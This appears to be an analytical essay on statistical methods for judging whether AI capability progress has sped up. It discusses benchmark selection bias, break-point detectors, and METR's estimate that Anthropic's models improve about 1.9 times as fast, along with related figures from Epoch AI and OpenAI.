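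No published study appears to have used any of these methods to correct a general capability trend for the choice of tasks. The obstacle is that there is no agreed list of all tasks. Post-stratification requires knowing each group's share of the population, and prediction-powered inference requires a prediction for every item. Gans proposes weighting the tasks in older language benchmarks such as GLUE by how often people use AI for each, but this requires data on usage. Lists of occupations or freelance jobs can supply weights for paid work, but only for the kinds of work that someone has tested.

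If benchmark builders never include a kind of task, its probability of selection, π, is zero, so the weight 1/π is undefined. A statistical model can still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the untested tasks resemble the tested ones.

A trend can survive a biased sample of tasks under a condition that Meng's identity makes precise. If two models attempt the same tasks, the formula applies to the gain on each task:

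error in the average gain = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where σ is now the standard deviation of the gains across all tasks, and ρ is the correlation between a task's gain and its being in the benchmark. A benchmark full of unusually easy tasks can therefore measure progress correctly if models improve at them no faster than at other tasks. But the tolerance is small. In the example of 1,000 tasks out of 10 million, with a σ of 0.5, a ρ of 0.001 would make the measured gain wrong by 5 points.

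Comparing ρ from year to year does not show whether this condition holds. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to a study of vaccination surveys, argues that ρ does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, and that it can rise without any increase in sampling bias. In the PRISM figures, for example, ρ rose from 0.029 to 0.042 as the sample grew, while the bias stayed the same.

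The census study suggests that it would be more practical to combine a large biased sample with a small random one that records the same outcome. An evaluator could define a list of tasks, such as a company's research requests over a month, draw a few hundred at random, and pay people to grade the results from several generations of models. The random draw would protect the estimates from selection bias, and the existing benchmarks could make them more precise. The conclusions would apply only to the tasks on that list.

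## Whether progress has sped up, by three capability indices

To test whether AI progress has sped up, analysts divide the rate of improvement after a chosen date by the rate before it. This acceleration ratio is 1 if the pace has stayed the same and 2 if it has doubled. Dividing cancels errors that scale both rates by the same factor. If an index records only half of every real gain, both measured rates are half their true size, and the ratio is still correct. But if it records half of each gain before the date and 60% after it, the ratio will be 1.2 even though the real pace has not changed.

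Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a version of the same capability index, and all three have supplied evidence on whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's ratio matters for its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the change.

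In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report was less sure, and that METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on expected rather than observed progress. No published estimate is precise enough to tell a ratio of 1.8 from one of 2.1.

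### A detector that looks for a break

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to detect accelerations from the estimated capabilities and release dates of record-setting models. A program fits two connected straight lines to these data, estimating both slopes and the date where the lines meet. It signals an acceleration if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeds a threshold, such as 2.

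In the real data, the program put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a leading model's odds of success would have doubled every year before the break and quadrupled every year after it. The ratio was just short of the threshold of 2, so the detector did not signal an acceleration.

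Ho and colleagues also tested the detector on simulated data. They generated scores for models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, on benchmarks that became harder at a steady rate. With a moderate amount of noise, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When the simulated models did not accelerate, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered.

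Letting the program choose the date probably contributes to the false alarms. If several models released around the same time happen to score below the trend, two lines that meet at that date will fit better than one, and the second will be steeper.

An alarm from a detector with this error rate can justify a closer look but not much more. Suppose an acceleration occurs in 30 of 100 periods and the detector detects 27 of them. It will also raise false alarms in about 27 of the other 70 periods, so only about half of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and recommend combining it with other evidence.

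In April 2026 Epoch AI tried a method less sensitive to noise. Epoch compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this. A curve that fits noise tends to predict badly.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the public index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

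The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

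Even among the measures that accelerated, the size of the change varies. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on its public index in April 2024, but by only 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. METR had suggested in its original study that the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024, which would be a 75% acceleration.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

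Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its internal index, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. METR used this index when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

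The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, so a year of recent progress could equal 13 to 35 months of earlier progress. The low end is well below the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the choice of analysis. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

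METR's result and Epoch AI's concern different changes in pace, so METR's does not confirm Epoch AI's. METR's overall judgement compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of which falls within the fast period that Epoch AI found after April 2024. If both ratios applied to the same models, progress would now be about 3.7 times as fast as in 2023.

The blogger nostalgebraist disputes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up once, at different times. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, which held the lead for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor of about two.

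The public scores fit this account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has an ECI of 130, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) had 146.9 in this September's edition, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) has 174. Scores therefore rose by about 13 points a year between the first two models and 24 between the last two, a ratio of 1.8. However, the ratio is sensitive to the middle score, because an error there raises one rate and lowers the other. Raising Sonnet 4.5's score by 2 points would reduce the ratio to 1.5, and lowering it by 2 points would increase the ratio to 2.2.

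### Why other developers' models lower the ratio

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' models would make earlier progress look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

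CAISI's results give the second explanation little support. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the public programming benchmark but lower on the unpublished one. If Anthropic tuned its models less, one would expect the reverse. However, these are only two programming tests of models from 2026, and the explanation mainly concerns earlier models.

Both ratios could also be right. In this invented example, Anthropic's best model is 3 points behind the best model overall at the time of the break, and Anthropic takes the lead a year later.

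| | A year before the break | At the break | A year after the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 130 | 144 | 171 | 27 / 14 = 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 130 | 147 | 171 | 24 / 17 = 1.4 |

Closing a gap of only 3 points is enough to produce the difference between the two ratios. If such a gap closed, 1.9 would be correct for Anthropic and 1.4 for the most capable models overall.

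Tracking a single developer has an advantage over tracking the leading score, which can speed up even when no developer does. Suppose one company gains a steady 12 points a year and another, which starts 5 points behind, gains a steady 18. The second company takes the lead after ten months, and the leading score then rises 1.5 times as fast as before.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share grew.

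### Unreleased models

METR's data include models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists one from 2022 and three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a ratio of 1.7, and that METR attributes its own higher ratio to data from new unreleased models.

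Including unreleased models reduces one kind of selection, since a company may delay or cancel a release for reasons unrelated to capability. But nearly all the unreleased models in the data are recent. Anthropic presumably also had unreleased models in 2024 that were ahead of its public ones, and leaving those out makes recent progress look faster. If the earlier rate was 14 points a year, about 3 extra points at the end of a one-year period would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9.

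Dating models inconsistently can also distort the measured pace of progress. Suppose an analyst dates public models by their release but unreleased ones by the end of training, two months before they would have come out. A gain that would have taken twelve months between releases would then appear to take ten, making the pace look 20% faster.

The unreleased models also help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier leading models, by the company's own calculation. That trend rises 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of progress. Such a jump raises the measured rate for any period that includes it, even if no similar jump follows.

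thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a jump with no other change. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. With an earlier rate of 14 points a year, forecasters who accept this version would expect about 23 points in the next year, compared with 27 for those who extend METR's 1.9.

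### Saturated benchmarks and redacted evidence

METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the estimate for a new model depends on the few tests that are still hard for it. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting found that the other models' scores had all shifted slightly too, and inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them with the smaller set.

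Using the same smaller set of tests for every model keeps the comparison consistent but makes it depend more on each test. If one of 11 equally informative tests overstates a model's capability by 20 points, the model's average rises by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 points if there were 25 tests. The estimated recent rate of progress will be too high if Anthropic's recent training happens to suit the remaining tests. The index will miss real progress if errors in the questions prevent any model from scoring much higher.

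Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The scores in the public version also came from Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

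The redactions are another form of selection, since the company under assessment decided which evidence readers could see. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, which may be true, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff could state their overall conclusions freely, though they acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect their future access to companies.

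Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies speed up too. This is a reasonable concern about revealing research methods, but it applies less to old benchmark scores. If Anthropic published those scores with the models' dates, outsiders could at least recalculate the ratio.

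The evidence for why progress has sped up is weaker than the evidence that it has. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not responsible, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also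 depends on computing power for experiments. nostalgebraist asks whether the change at Anthropic is simply the effect of large-scale training on reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's internal index

In November, OpenAI reported progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal index. Epoch AI's public index shows 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models since late 2024. The ratio of these rates, 1.17, does not measure acceleration, because they come from different indices and overlapping periods.

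| | Epoch AI's 2025 paper | METR's assessment | OpenAI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38, from a public collection | Mostly Anthropic's own | Internal selection |
| Models | Record-setters from any developer | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | OpenAI's |
| Dividing date | April 2024 | October 2025 | August 2025 |
| Result | 0.352 units a year, then 0.689 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 16.4 points a year |

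A point on OpenAI's index may not be the same size as a point on the public one. On the public index, a point is one twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even if OpenAI uses the same two models as anchors, a different set of benchmarks can change the size of that gap relative to later gains. If the gap were 15% smaller on OpenAI's benchmarks and later gains were the same size on both, 14 points on the public index would be about 16.5 on OpenAI's, which would be enough to explain the whole difference.

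The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. On the public index, the leading score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 169 in early November 2026, or about 15 points a year. OpenAI's models set both records, so its internal figure is close to the public rate over much the same period. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, bringing the average rate since August 2025 to about 19 points a year. That one release changed the rate by more than the difference between OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's.

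OpenAI's figure is compatible with no recent acceleration or with a modest one. To calculate a ratio, OpenAI would have to compare that figure with an earlier rate from the same index.

### Benchmarks written in response to current models

People often design new benchmarks around the failures of the best current models, so critics can object that a rising index partly reflects benchmark design.

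Because the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty, a harder test does not make progress look faster if its questions are equally hard for all models of a given capability. This condition fails when builders select questions because one particular model failed them, since this lowers that model's score but not those of later models.

The bias mainly affects the newest model. Suppose a model's estimated capability falls by 1 point once builders have written tests around its failures, and this has happened to every model except the latest. The gaps between the older models are correct, since all of them have lost a point, but the last gap is 1 point too large. If the true rate is 14 points a year and the last gap covers three months, progress over those months appears to be 4.5 points instead of 3.5, or 29% faster. Once builders have written tests around the latest model too, its estimate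 also falls by a point, and the false acceleration appears at the next model instead.

Over a full year, the same error would raise the measured gain only from 14 points to 15. A ratio of 1.9 would require each model to lose almost 13 points after builders targeted it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's public score rose by 4.4 points between two editions of the index. This is only one model, and its score may have risen for other reasons, but this kind of effect is unlikely to explain all of METR's result.

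A slower change in what builders test could matter more. They tend to write benchmarks for work that models have just begun to do, such as operating a computer, and developers then train models on that work. Suppose models improve by 20 points a year at this newer work and by 10 at everything else. If the newer work's share of the index rises from half to 80%, the average rate rises from 15 points a year to 18. The index would show a ratio of 1.2 even though models had not sped up at either kind of work.

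Analysts could test for the first problem by using each model's scores only on benchmarks older than the model, because the choice of questions distorts its scores on newer ones. However, the estimates would become less precise, since scores of old models on new tests also help to link the generations. Older benchmarks have also had more time to leak into training data.

A simpler version would recalculate METR's ratio using only benchmarks published before October 2025. Nobody could have written these in response to later models, and their mix of tasks would stay the same on both sides of the break. If the ratio remained near 1.9, neither kind of change in the tests could explain it. A lower ratio would be ambiguous, because saturation also flattens scores on old tests.

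Another approach is to use questions that people write for other purposes. The organisers of the AIME competition, for example, write new questions each year for school pupils, without regard to which model leads. Leading models now solve nearly all of them, so this approach would need much harder problems from a similarly independent source.

The simulations of Ho and colleagues don't address this objection, because their benchmarks become harder at a steady rate regardless of how fast models improve. If builders wrote harder tests whenever models improved quickly, the detector's false alarm rate could differ from 38%.

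### Whether a point always means the same amount

Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but no one has shown that a 10-point gain on a capability index is the same improvement at 130 as at 160.

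Suppose three models released a year apart have capability values of 0, 1 and 3. The gains are 1 and 2, so the pace of progress has doubled. If we replace each value v with log₂(1 + v), the values become 0, 1 and 2, and the pace is constant. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which scale is right.

One can reply that, if the index's equation fits, a doubled rate has a precise meaning in terms of the odds of success, as in the example where the odds first doubled every year and then quadrupled every year. Lewis's objection still applies to further conclusions, such as that the models' usefulness or danger is growing twice as fast, because an increase in the odds from 1 to 2 may matter much more to users than one from 100 to 200.

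Agreement with METR's time horizons does not show whether progress has sped up, because the comparison uses the logarithm of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every five months, progress is steady on the logarithmic scale but accelerates in hours.

Comparing developers is a better test of whether the pace really changed, because a break caused only by the scale should appear at the same score for every developer, whenever each one reaches it. Shortly before OpenAI sped up in 2024, its best model was GPT-4o, which scored roughly 129 on the public scale. Anthropic passed that score in June 2024 without speeding up, and its break came more than a year later, at around 147.

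A distorted scale therefore cannot easily explain why OpenAI sped up at 129 and Anthropic did not. It could still have exaggerated the size of either company's change. nostalgebraist also describes the data for Anthropic's break as sparse and noisy.

Some conclusions do not depend on equal units. In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public index, and by November 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead of OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore gained more than OpenAI over this period on any scale that keeps the models in this order, but the order alone does not show whether either company was improving faster than before.
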